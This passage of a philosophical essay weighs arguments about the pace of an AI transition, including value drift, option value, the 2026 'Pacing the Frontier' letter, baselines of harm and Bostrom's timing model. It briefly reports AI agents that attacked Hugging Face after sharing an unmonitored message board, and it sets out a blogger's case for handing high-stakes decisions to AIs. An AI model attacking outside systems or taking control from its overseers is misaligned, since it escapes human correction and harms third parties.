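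Hanson is therefore right that present values would change even if everybody left them alone, so an opponent of a posthuman transition can't assume that preventing it would preserve them. What Australians want for their children, for example, changed in forty years. Hanson's stronger premise, that human values could drift arbitrarily far, has much less support, because known societies differ within limits and some changes have partly reversed. Mowshowitz has a good case that many people of the past would accept the abolition of slavery, but a weak case that they would accept most of the other changes in values.

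Past changes in human values are a poor precedent for either side. People who are glad of them are judging by the values those changes gave them, and enslaved people, who gained most from abolition, would have chosen it at once if anyone had asked them. Anyone who wants the next large change to be one that people endorse can't assume this will happen on its own, whether the successors are human or artificial.

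## Whether speed and irreversibility make the difference

Even if human values would go on changing anyway, an opponent of an AI transition can object that the transition would change them too fast, or in a way that nobody could undo. The objection about speed combines three worries: people may be unable to adapt, institutions may have no time to notice and correct mistakes, and the people alive when the change begins may have no say in what replaces them. A fast change can raise one of these worries without the others. For example, a heart transplant changes a patient in an afternoon, and he may need a year to get used to it, but he has agreed to it and a team is watching for anything that goes wrong.

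### One percent a generation

In his recorded conversation with Hanson, Aaronson called the rate of change the key factor. As Lantz paraphrased him, people are fine with each generation changing by 1 percent, even though the changes eventually add up to a very different future. An abrupt takeover is much more alarming. Aaronson compared it to an alien invasion, or to *Homo sapiens* meeting an earlier human species, which our ancestors interbred with a little but mostly wiped out. He thought the difference was partly that people have much less opportunity to influence something that replaces them suddenly.

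His comparisons combine speed with violence, so they say little about speed alone. The arithmetic of slow change is more informative. Suppose each generation keeps 99 percent of the values it inherits and replaces the rest. After 100 generations, the share of the original values that remains is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

or about 37 percent. At 25 years to a generation, this takes 2,500 years, roughly the time since Plato. If each generation replaced 5 percent instead, less than 1 percent would remain. (The sum assumes that lost values never return and that every value is equally likely to go. The morals that Curry and colleagues found almost everywhere suggest that some are safer than others.)

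Gradual change therefore protects the process much better than the endpoint. The first generation might be as dismayed to see the hundredth as to see aliens land, but nobody lives through the whole change. Each generation grows up among people who share nearly all its values, and can argue with them and reject some of their ideas. A woman who lives to know her great-grandchildren will still share 97 percent of her values with them.

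By comparison, the future that worried Hanson in 2023 has a thousand years of cultural change, or 40 generations' worth, in a single decade. A woman who is 40 when the acceleration begins will have lived through 160 generations' worth of change by the time she is 80. At Aaronson's rate of 1 percent per generation, the world will then have kept only a fifth of the values it started with.

Hanson replied to Aaronson that change in AI will be continuous too, because each new version won't be very different from the last. That may be true, but it doesn't give Aaronson what he wanted, because small steps help only if people have time to react between them. If each version keeps 99 percent of the previous one's values, about 37 percent of the original values will remain after a hundred versions, whether those take 2,500 years or 100 days. In the second case, people would have only about three months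 to influence the result.

Hanson also mentioned that other people had told him they cared only about where change eventually led, not how fast it happened. Anyone with this view gets little comfort from slow drift, and should worry about humans a hundred generations from now almost as much as about AI.

### Calendar years and economic doublings

Hanson told Mowshowitz that he didn't expect change to happen faster than we could adapt, because our ability to adapt is one of the things that limits its speed. He said the economy now doubles roughly every 15 years. A few hundred years ago, doubling took 1,000 years, and 20,000 years ago it took a quarter of a million. He thought the economy could double every year and we would still be adapting. This suggests that change is better measured by how much happens than by how many years pass.

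| Doubling time | Doublings in a 40-year working life | Growth of the economy over that life |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000 years | 0.00016 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 years | 0.04 | 3% |
| 15 years | 2.7 | about 6-fold |
| 1 year | 40 | about a trillionfold |

People today live through about 67 times as many doublings as their ancestors did a few centuries ago, and most of them cope. This is evidence for Hanson's view, because cutting the doubling time from 15 years to one would be only a further fifteenfold increase.

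At today's growth rate, the economy still takes a large part of a career to double. A carpenter who spends three years retraining as an electrician would see it grow by about 15 percent while she studies. If it doubled every year, it would be eight times as large when she finished, and the job she had trained for might no longer exist. People can't shorten an apprenticeship or a childhood to keep up with economic growth.

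Digital minds might be able to adapt to such rapid change. In an economy that doubled every year, a mind running 15 times as fast as a human brain would experience 15 years between doublings, as we do now. For such a mind, counting events instead of years is a good reply. But a human in the same economy would go through a working life's worth of change, by today's standards, every two years and eight months. When Mowshowitz asked who "we" were, Hanson said he meant whoever the dominant actors in the economy are. If those are AIs, his prediction that we will adapt could come true even if no human adapted.

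Hanson's other defence was that most change now happens in the background, whereas the same rate of change was more disruptive a century ago, when people were leaving farms for cities and seeing their first cars. An economy of AIs might double every year by building data centres in the desert while human life went on much as before. This is a fair point about adaptation, since people don't have to adapt to what doesn't affect them. Mowshowitz thought people were barely coping with present rates of change, though neither man had measured how well they were coping. But even if people don't have to adapt, they are likely to have less influence over where the economy goes as more of it grows without involving them.

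In an earlier argument, Hanson himself explained why the calendar matters. *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”* reprints his reply to Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who had warned about superhuman AI. He already traced the fear of AI to faster change in general, as he would in 2023, and he explained the part that lifespans play. If change speeds up while people live as long as before, or longer, each of them will spend more of her life alongside younger, more powerful people whose values she dislikes. Acceleration therefore increases conflict between generations. (By this reasoning, a pill that gave a woman of sixty another century of health would also give her another century of disagreeing with her descendants.)

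Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted the world to slow down until somebody knew how to build AI with stable, desirable goals. Hanson called people who seek that much control over their successors "value totalitarians". He compared them to political totalitarians who sacrifice economic growth to keep power, though he admitted their solution deserved consideration. The label fits people who want to decide everything their successors will value, but not people who only want to be consulted before those successors take over.

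### Sixty years of British wages

An economy can adapt well while most people in it gain little. In *Engels' Pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) compared British output per worker with real wages, which measure what a worker's pay can buy. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent, but real wages rose by only 12 percent. Allen named this period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory workers in 1845. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123 percent compared with 90 percent.

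Allen argued that the gap arose because the new technology needed a great deal of capital. Profits rose at the expense of wages, and capital owners invested much of the money in more machinery, which eventually raised the demand for labour. Other historians dispute the size of the gap, and Gregory Clark's estimates show faster wage growth.

Sixty years is longer than a working life. A weaver who started work in 1780 would have retired or died before wages took off. So the dominant actors in an economy can adapt well for two generations before most people benefit.

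The episode counts against blaming speed itself, though. Output per worker grew by about 0.6 percent a year during the pause and about 1.1 percent a year afterwards, so workers did better when growth was faster. They did worse during the pause because the gains went to other people, and few workers could vote for anyone who might have shared the gains out. In Overcoming Bias' *This Time Is Always Different*, Hanson suggests insurance against job losses from AI, which would help with this kind of problem at any rate of growth. British wages recovered once factories needed more workers, but an economy run by AIs might never need them, so the insurance might have to pay out for a very long time.

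### Mistakes that spread before anyone notices

Speed is a bigger problem for correcting errors, because a fault can pass from one AI system to the next before anyone finds it. The number of later versions that inherit a fault is roughly the time it takes to find the fault divided by the time between versions.

A fault in an AI model can take a long time to find. According to Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI trained models for months while they had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and discovered this only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Suppose a fault takes 90 days to find. One successor will inherit it if a new model appears every 90 days, but 90 will if a new model appears every day, and the later ones will be much more capable than the model in which the fault began.

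Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst whom Mowshowitz quotes at length, expects something like the second case. He thinks that once AI systems can do all the work of AI research, a leap in ability that recently took three to six months will take 24 hours or less. He bases this partly on the trend in release dates, which he calculates would reach one new leading model a day by January 2027. But extending the trend assumes that nothing will interrupt it, and Hammond himself doubts whether daily releases would make sense.

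Counting events instead of years works better here than it did for the carpenter. AI auditors could run as fast as the systems they inspect. If they found a fault within a day, releasing a new model every day would be no worse than releasing one every quarter and taking a quarter to find its faults. But somebody would then have to check the auditors, and courts and parliaments work at human speed. If a law took a year to pass, 365 new versions would be released in that time.

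### The value of being able to say no later

A mistake that people can reverse does less harm than one they can't. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open while there is still something to learn. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out a version of the idea in 1974 for decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness.

Imagine that a society can adopt a new technology now or wait, and that there are only two periods to consider. The technology is equally likely to be good or bad. If it is good, it brings a gain of 60 in each period, and if it is bad, a loss of 50. Once adopted, it is permanent. Adopting it now is worth, on average,

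½ × 120 − ½ × 100 = 10.

Suppose that by the second period everybody will know whether the technology is good. Then a society that waits can adopt it only if it is, and waiting is worth

½ × 60 + ½ × 0 = 30.

Waiting is better even though the technology is a good bet on average. A society that waited but had to adopt the technology anyway would expect to gain only 5, so the option to reject it is worth 25.

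The result depends on irreversibility. If people could abandon a bad technology after one period, adopting it now would be worth ½ × 120 − ½ × 50, or 35, which is more than waiting is worth. The result also depends on how likely waiting is to reveal the answer. If the chance is only 20 percent, waiting is worth 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5, or 10, the same as adopting the technology irreversibly now.

This reason for staying with the present does not depend on status quo bias. The society waits because it could still make the transition later but could not undo it. Where waiting is the irreversible choice, the same reasoning favours acting. A couple who keep putting off having children until they feel more certain will eventually be too old to have them. Delaying AI also involves permanent losses, including the deaths of people it might have saved.

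Option value also requires the present to remain stable. If human values are drifting, the people who choose in the second period may disagree with those who decided to wait about what counts as a good result. This hardly matters over five or ten years, but over several centuries it might matter more than anything learned by waiting.

### Centuries of reflection

The philosopher Toby Ord defended a very long wait in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He thought humanity should first reach "existential security", where the risk of extinction or a comparable disaster is low and stays low. It should then undertake the long reflection that MacAskill also favours, and only afterwards try to achieve its potential. Ord wanted people to be confident about their broad aims before taking any bold step that might be irreversible, such as genetically improving human biology or letting people adopt a wide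 variety of new biological forms. So his proposal would postpone most posthuman transitions, though he doesn't reject them.

Hanson began his objections in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, a 2021 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, with the fact that irreversible change is common. Within a few decades, many small local choices add up to changes that nobody could undo without enormous effort. Preventing a nuclear war requires control over a few exceptional dangers, but preventing all irreversible change for centuries would require control over nearly everything. Ord had hoped to manage with a bare minimum of binding international rules, because he feared that a stronger world government might turn totalitarian or lock in bad values. Hanson argued that this minimum might be enough for existential security but could not prevent all irreversible change.

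He also doubted that the reflection would end, because after centuries in a static world of discussion, many people would come to think such a world ideal. If leaving it required a strong consensus, a small group could prevent that forever. Felix Stocker raised a similar doubt in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*. In a passage that Hanson quotes, he asks why people would ever want to stop if they could run a collective philosophy project for 10,000 years.

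In the two-period example, suppose the authority in charge of waiting might never lift the ban, so that society gains nothing. Waiting is still better than going ahead unless the chance of that is above two thirds. But if the authority might instead become a tyranny as bad as the technology at its worst, with a loss of 100, waiting is better only if the chance of tyranny is below about 15 percent. So someone who expects a world government to be dangerous can accept the theory of option value and still refuse to wait.

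Hanson also argues that people learn little by waiting. He told Grace to imagine people in 1960 who spent 20 years thinking about computers before building any more. He thought they would have come up with very little, because people learn about many things by doing them. Stocker agreed that nobody could solve moral philosophy in a vacuum. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that restricting physical progress could weaken people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress.

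This is a strong objection to pure contemplation. But the people of 1960 already had computers and could have learned a lot by studying them, even if they had built nothing more powerful. People could likewise go on testing and taking apart today's AI systems while delaying the most powerful new ones. They also need to understand their own aims, and experience with AI may not help much with that.

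One contributor to a discussion of Hanson's post, *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, thought the real disagreement was about values. On this reading, Hanson would accept that a long reflection makes the future more likely to be good by present standards, but he doesn't share that goal. That explains why he thinks it would sacrifice too much, but it doesn't answer his claim that a regime of reflection might never end. People who want the future to satisfy present values have as much reason to fear that as he does.

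Hanson allowed that people might slow change "in a few limited areas for limited times" before important decisions. His case against waiting is strongest when the wait lasts centuries, as Ord had in mind, and much weaker when it lasts a year or two in one industry.

### The 2026 proposals to slow AI development

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the letter. The signatories warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research and improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools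 for slowing AI development. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague.

As Mowshowitz emphasised, they did not ask anybody to slow down yet. Their request applies the idea of option value. In the two-period example, a society that has no means of waiting must accept 10 even though waiting is worth 30, so it should be willing to give up as much as 20 to gain the means. OpenAI's Dean Ball made the same case without numbers. He didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent not to have a plan for one.

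The letter relies mainly on the worry that mistakes will happen faster than people can correct them. The signatories wanted time to address emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. Pachocki wanted time too. Robin Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026) quotes him as saying that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling at maximum speed for much longer. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), state lawmakers who had sponsored AI safety laws similarly called on the companies to agree on a pace and work together until progress on safety had clearly overtaken progress on capabilities. In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally, the news agency ANI reported. Outside evaluators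 could help find mistakes sooner, whatever the pace of development.

Some supporters worried more about adaptation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a podcast that developers might have to slow down to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Hammond noted that because human researchers worked slowly, everyone used to have time to study each model before the next arrived. He wanted companies to create such gaps deliberately.

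Hardly anyone argued that existing people have a right to a say in what replaces them. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI came closest, arguing that democratic processes should set the pace of progress and that the public can't decide without information from the companies. But voting on the pace wouldn't let people choose where that progress leads. Ball explained that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. That might satisfy an auditor with better tools, but it would do little for the carpenter or for anyone who doubts that the transition should happen at all.

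Soares criticised the letter along these lines, granting that society might need to buy time but dismissing security measures and oversight as useless once AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. If he is right, taking longer to build an uncontrollable superintelligence would only postpone the disaster, unless people used the time to learn to control one or decided not to build it.

The most common reply to the proposals is that no company can reasonably slow down alone. This is an objection to acting without coordination, and the signatories raised it themselves. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving disagrees with it, because he thinks the situation is now so dangerous that stopping alone would be rational. He also thinks that if one company stopped, it would be easier for others to stop.

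Hanson's more fundamental reply, in *This Time Is Always Different*, is that nearly every big change of the past few centuries was unprecedented in some respect, and that regions that blocked such changes have on average done badly as a result. He would therefore need concrete reasons to expect AI to be unusually bad, and he doesn't think its speed is one. He adds that the powers needed for a global pause seem "scary huge", and that committees have usually kept blocking big changes, with no known case of one holding back a change until it seemed good and then allowing it.

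His record of past changes is useful evidence about ordinary mistakes, such as the resistance to nuclear power, which Aaronson also regrets. It provides little evidence about irreversible global disasters, because a civilisation that had suffered one would not survive to record it. Committees do sometimes lift a pause, however. In 1974, leading biologists called for a pause on some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules. But they were a small profession with few commercial rivals, and they had to keep their agreement for only a few months. AI companies would have to keep theirs with billions of dollars at stake, and the US and Chinese governments would have to trust each other to enforce it.

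## What an AI transition should be compared with, and who must justify what

People who want to delay AI and people who want to speed it up both assume something about what would happen otherwise. They often leave this assumption unstated, although it can decide the argument by itself.

Suppose, for illustration, that a world now scores 10 on some measure of how well things are going. Without powerful AI, wars, ageing populations and worsening values will lower its score to 6 by the end of the century. If companies go on building AI as they do now, it will score 8. If people steered AI as well as they could, it would score 15.

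| Compared with | Its score | An AI transition that scores 8 is |
|---|---|---|
| The present | 10 | a loss of 2 |
| The future without AI | 6 | a gain of 2 |
| The best steered future | 15 | a missed chance of 7 |

An opponent can therefore say AI will leave us two points worse off, and a supporter can say it will leave us two points better off, even when they agree on every fact about the future.

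Somebody choosing among the futures doesn't need a baseline. She can rank them 15, 8 and 6, and leave out the present, because nobody can stay there. The harder question is whether 15 is really available. Suppose that steering requires a pause, which works with probability *q* but otherwise hardens into a permanent ban, so that the world ends up at 6. Trying it is better than carrying on if

15*q* + 6(1 − *q*) > 8,

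which means that *q* must be above 2/9, or about 22 percent. At this point the dispute is about whether governments are competent enough to manage a pause, and no choice of baseline will settle it.

The scores also depend on who assigns them. Part of the fall from 10 to 6 might come from our descendants no longer caring about what we care about. They might give their own world a 10 and ours a 6. A conservative about value can openly score the future by what people cherish now, but someone who claims to be impartial has to explain why we should use our scores rather than theirs.

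### Harm, and people who would otherwise never exist

Baselines matter more for claims about harm, because a person who is harmed has a complaint. On the temporal account, an event harms a person if it leaves her worse off than she was before. On the counterfactual account, it must leave her worse off than she would have been without it. If a woman's life follows the scores in the table, the AI transition harms her on the temporal account but benefits her on the counterfactual one.

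The temporal account gives the wrong result for some medical treatments. Suppose a woman with failing eyesight uses drops that slow the disease, and a year later she sees less well than when she started. The drops still helped her. Similarly, if the world would decline without AI, we could easily mistake a transition that slows the decline for a harmful one, because the world would still be worse off than before.

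The counterfactual account gives absurd results when someone else would have caused the same harm. Suppose one assassin poisons a man's coffee while another waits outside to shoot him a minute later. The man would have died anyway, so on this account the poisoner has hardly harmed him. An AI company uses the same defense when it says that a competitor would soon build the same system. All its competitors can say this too, and if they are right, no single company makes much difference, even though together they determine whether the system is built. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. To judge the industry as a whole, we should ask what would happen if none of the companies built the system.

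Neither account works well for people who have not been born. Who is born depends on exactly when their parents conceive, and a large change in how people live will alter who meets whom, and when. After a few generations, a future with AI and a future without it would contain entirely different people. A woman born in 2150 into the world that scores 8, with a life well worth living, has no earlier state to compare it with. Nor would she have a better life in the steered future, because she would not exist in it.

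Parfit called this the non-identity problem. He concluded that an outcome can be worse even when it is worse for nobody. He thought that if two possible futures would contain the same number of people, the worse future is the one whose people would be worse off, even if the two futures contain different people. So we can still say that 8 is worse than 15, but not that it is worse for the woman born in 2150.

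The problem is most obvious for AI successors, who would owe their existence to the transition. If nobody builds a civilisation of happy digital minds, the world may lose something of great value, but supporters can't say that those minds were wronged, because they never existed. A transition could most clearly harm or benefit the people alive when it starts.

### How a baseline can hide a choice

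In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the US Supreme Court struck down a state law that limited bakers to ten hours of work a day and sixty a week. The majority thought the state had interfered with the freedom of employers and workers to make their own contracts. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in his article *Lochner's Legacy* (1987) and his book *The Partial Constitution* (1993) that the judges had treated the existing distribution of property and bargaining power as natural, so they saw the government as neutral only when it left that distribution alone.

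But the law had helped to create that distribution. Judges had decided what counted as property, which contracts courts would enforce and how workers could pressure an employer. Sunstein called the judges' mistake "status quo neutrality". He saw a different baseline in *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish* (1937), which upheld a minimum wage for women. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that when employers pay too little to live on, the public has to support their workers and in effect subsidises the employers. From that baseline, having no minimum wage looked like the partisan policy.

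Governments already decide whether a company may train AI on other people's books, who pays when an AI agent breaks into somebody's computers, and how quickly a data centre can connect to the electricity grid. It is therefore misleading to describe a limit on AI training as intervention and the absence of one as leaving the industry alone, as people often do. Under different rules AI would develop at a different speed, and that speed would seem just as natural. Sunstein's argument also applies to opponents of AI if they treat today's distribution of power among human beings as though nobody had imposed it.

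He showed that a baseline needs a defence, not that the existing one is wrong. After reading him, a judge might still think that freedom of contract is worth protecting, but she would have to explain why.

### A presumption in favour of what exists

Richard Whately, an Oxford logician who later became Archbishop of Dublin, gave a classic defence of the opposite rule in his *Elements of Rhetoric* (1828). He held that there is a presumption in favour of every existing institution, so that even if most institutions could be improved, whoever proposes a change must give a reason for it, because change is not good in itself. He compared a debater who has this presumption on his side but accepts the burden of proof anyway to troops who leave a fort they might have held and risk defeat in the open.

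Whately's presumption only determines who wins if nobody offers an argument. He did not mean that existing institutions are probably good. To justify giving existing things more weight than this presumption does, we need a reason to think they are better than they look.

Edmund Burke argued in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) that each person's private stock of reason is small, and that people would do better to draw on what nations have accumulated over the ages. G. K. Chesterton turned a similar thought into a rule in *The Thing* (1929). A reformer who sees no use for a fence across a road must first find out what it is for, and only then might he be allowed to destroy it.

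*The Secret of Our Success* (2015), by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, gives a good example of knowledge that nobody can state. Bitter cassava contains compounds that release cyanide. In the Colombian Amazon, Tukanoan women scrape, grate and wash the roots, then leave them for two days before baking them. The women could not explain why this method protects people. Boiling alone removes the bitterness and prevents immediate illness, so a cook might conclude that the other steps are unnecessary. If she skipped them, her family could develop chronic poisoning years later, with no obvious cause.

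Something similar may be true of society's dependence on human labour, which Kulveit and colleagues credit with keeping states and markets responsive to people. Nobody designed that dependence as a safeguard, and most people experience it mainly as an obligation to work. Chesterton's rule would require anyone who plans to end it to find out first what other functions it serves.

This case for a presumption has limits. A practice that survives has not destroyed the society that follows it, but it may still be terrible for many of the people in that society, as slavery was for thousands of years. Inherited customs also reflect the conditions in which people tried them, and nobody has tried them alongside minds more capable than ours. Burke himself accepted gradual reform and thought that a state that could not change could not preserve itself.

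The companies now racing to build superhuman AI can't use Burke's argument either. Their race is only a few years old, too recent to have accumulated wisdom over generations. A worldwide ban on AI research would also be untested, so a follower of Burke should be wary of both the race and the ban.

### Precaution and its rival

Environmental law has a more formal rule about who bears the burden of proof. The Rio Declaration of 1992 states a mild version of the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, goes further and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity, rather than on the public.

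The transhumanist philosopher Max More proposed his proactionary principle in 2004 as an alternative to the precautionary principle. He argued that people who want to restrict a technology should have to justify the restriction, because the freedom to innovate is highly valuable, even critical, to humanity. In his view, they should rely on science instead of popular fears, count the opportunities a restriction would destroy, and keep their measures in proportion to the likely harm.

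Sunstein attacked the strong version of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Banning a technology also creates risks, such as leaving illnesses uncured that it might have cured, so a rule against anything potentially harmful would forbid the ban too. In his view, the principle seems to offer guidance only because people notice the dangers of a new thing and overlook those of the old one. He had made the same complaint about the *Lochner* judges.

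More avoids that mistake by counting lost opportunities, but his principle still favours going ahead when the evidence is poor. This is reasonable for inventions that fail on a small scale. Early boilers exploded one at a time, so people could learn from the failures and build safer ones. The case for going ahead is much weaker when a technology's first serious failure might kill everyone who could have learned from it.

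Both principles assign the burden according to who wants to do something new. It would be better to look at the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that going ahead is the right choice. If going ahead wrongly would cost *A*, and refusing wrongly would cost *B*, the expected loss from going ahead is (1 − *p*)*A* and from refusing is *pB*. Going ahead is better only if

*p* > *A*/(*A* + *B*).

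Criminal courts use a rule of roughly this kind. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only if it is more than 10/11 (about 91 percent) sure of guilt. Similarly, if building superintelligence wrongly would be nine times as bad as wrongly refusing to build it, its developers need to be 90 percent sure that building it is right. The formula contains no term for the status quo, so the threshold would be the same if superintelligence were an old idea and refusing to build it a new one.

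### Counting deaths under the status quo

Twenty years after proposing the reversal test, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tried to estimate what would be lost by refusing to build superintelligence or by delaying it. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive is on course to die too. He therefore compared building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it, and rejected the common comparison to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person takes a pointless risk.

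His simplest model considers only how long existing people can expect to live. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumed that superintelligence, if it went well, would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone, launching it now raises life expectancy when

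(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or whenever *x* is below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on a cure for ageing. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average life, the limit falls to 33 percent.

The alternative to launching now may be launching later, after more work on safety. Bostrom's next model balances the lives saved by this work against the lives lost during the wait. If the risk starts at 50 percent and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year, the best wait is 9.4 years, which leaves a risk of about 19 percent at launch. Another year would lower the risk by just under two percentage points. But about 2.5 percent of people would die in that year, and four fifths of them would otherwise have survived the launch and received their 1,400 years of life, so the gain and the loss roughly cancel. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best wait is only eight months, and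 if it starts at 5 percent, it is best not to wait.

These results change when people care less about the distant future. In the basic model, if the risk is 50 percent and safety work is making no progress, launching immediately is best. If people value each year 3 percent less than the one before, never launching is best. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, launching is better again.

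In more elaborate versions, Bostrom separated the years before anyone can build AGI from a possible pause between building it and releasing it widely. He expected safety work to go fastest just after AGI is built, because researchers could then test the actual system. His advice was "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 50 percent. If nobody can change when AGI arrives, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years after it does. If people can speed up its arrival, the best plan is to release it 3.7 years earlier than the world would otherwise have got it.

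Bostrom calls that original date the default, so his argument has two baselines. When he writes that the baseline is not safe, he means a world without superintelligence in which people go on dying. But he calculates how much to hurry or pause by comparing each plan with a world in which AI development continues on its present course.

The comparison also depends on what else people do about ageing. If AGI already exists and the risk is 50 percent, the best pause is 1.3 years at present death rates. If other medical advances had already cut the death rate to 0.07 percent a year, the best pause would be 6.3 years, and nearly 15 if people also discounted the future at 1.5 percent a year instead of 3. Anyone who wants more time to make AI safe therefore has a reason to fund research on ageing.

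### Who consented to the operation

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom found Bostrom's paper shocking from someone who had done so much to draw attention to the risk of extinction. He objected that Bostrom counted only people alive today, and mainly their well-being. Many people also want humanity to continue after their own deaths. Haggstrom doubted that the average person would take seriously an offer of a thousand-year life in return for even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030.

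A commenter on a copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. If the people of 1900 had been offered a 90 percent risk of extinction in exchange for 1,400 years of life each, the simple model would have favoured accepting. We would then probably never have existed, and because of the non-identity problem, we could not complain.

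Bostrom replied that he was not presenting this as the right moral view, all things considered, but as something that might be one part of a more complicated view and was worth working out separately. He added that governments already spend far more on the present population than on people in the remote future. The paper states that its analysis does not support any particular policy. Still, Bostrom wrote on his website that it is "clear" that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, while the copy on the forum says only that this is plausible.

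Another problem follows from a footnote in the paper, where Bostrom allows that the probability of doom could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A launch with a 19 percent risk of killing everyone would then score the same on life expectancy as a treatment that is certain to kill 19 percent of people, about 1.5 billion, and gives the rest very long lives. Few people would permit that treatment, and the launch is arguably worse, because if it fails nobody survives to have descendants. Life expectancy is therefore important, but it can't be the only consideration.

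The comparison with surgery also raises the question of consent. A heart patient decides for herself whether to have the operation, but an AI launch would affect everyone at once. Bostrom recognises that people's interests differ. A man of 85 has little to lose from an early launch, while a girl of ten could wait decades and still benefit. Haggstrom thought that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a total ban, so he asked for consent from a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom answered in the discussion that people can study the consequences of a decision without settling who should make it. That is true, but such a study wouldn't give anyone permission to launch, just as a surgeon's figures can help a patient decide without giving the surgeon permission to operate.

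### A ban until somebody shows it is safe

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, assigns the burden much as Haggstrom would. Its signatories, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence at least until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. Developers would therefore have to supply evidence of safety and win the public's consent before going ahead.

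By Bostrom's figures, about 62 million people will die in each year that a ban on superintelligence lasts. The ban would cause most of these deaths only if superintelligence would otherwise have arrived that year, worked as intended and delivered its cures in time. But it might cause some of them, and people who sign a statement supporting the ban should count those, just as Bostrom should count the people who will never be born if the launch of superintelligence goes wrong.

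The two proposals also conflict over where evidence comes from. Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the real system to study. Under the Statement, they would need a consensus on safety before they built it. Studying weaker systems might provide enough evidence for that consensus, but if it didn't, a temporary ban could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could go wrong, along with secret military projects and a powerful enforcement agency that outlives its purpose.

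Signatories can give good reasons, unrelated to any preference for the status quo, for accepting these risks. Developers know more about their systems than anyone else does, so they are in the best position to produce the evidence. They would also be endangering people who have not agreed to it. An aircraft manufacturer has to show that a new plane is safe before it carries passengers, even though those passengers lose something by waiting, and people don't generally regard this requirement as a bias in favour of old planes.

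### Whether humans should keep control

Bostrom and the signatories mostly discuss what superintelligence might do to or for human beings. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argued in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that this leaves out most of those affected. He wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI and published the essay as a personal guest post. He thinks humans should eventually let AIs make nearly all high-stakes decisions, provided that the AIs are aligned, stable, far more intelligent than people and willing to change their values in response to moral argument. The AIs should first have proved themselves on smaller decisions, such as running a company.

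An obvious objection to handing control to AIs is that it would take away humanity's say in its own future. Bentham's Bulldog replied that the course we are already on would probably exclude many more beings. He expects almost all future minds to be digital, and cites Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion of them for every human. If humans stay in charge, they may deny these minds any rights, as people have often done to those different from them. If digital minds get the vote, they will soon outvote humans. He thinks somebody will be disenfranchised either way, and that it is better for a small human minority to lose control than for everyone else never to have any. As a compromise, humans could keep the solar system while reflective AIs governed the rest of the universe.

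He replies similarly to people who fear that the AIs' conclusions would seem alien. Human values will drift over long periods unless somebody locks them in, so the future will look alien in any case, and a handoff only needs to be better than the alternative. His rough guess is that a future governed by a fair compromise among reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of one that followed the correct morality, if there is one. He also guesses that an unguided future would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise.

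These arguments are useful against anyone who assumes that keeping humans in charge is fair to everybody. But Bentham's Bulldog treats a vast digital population as part of the default, though people could decide not to create one. If they created only as many digital minds as they were willing to treat as equals, nobody would have to lose the vote. The minds that never existed would not be disenfranchised, just as people who stay childless don't wrong the children they never conceive. He could answer that a smaller population would waste an enormous amount of possible happiness, but that would be an argument about value, which his argument about fairness would no longer support.

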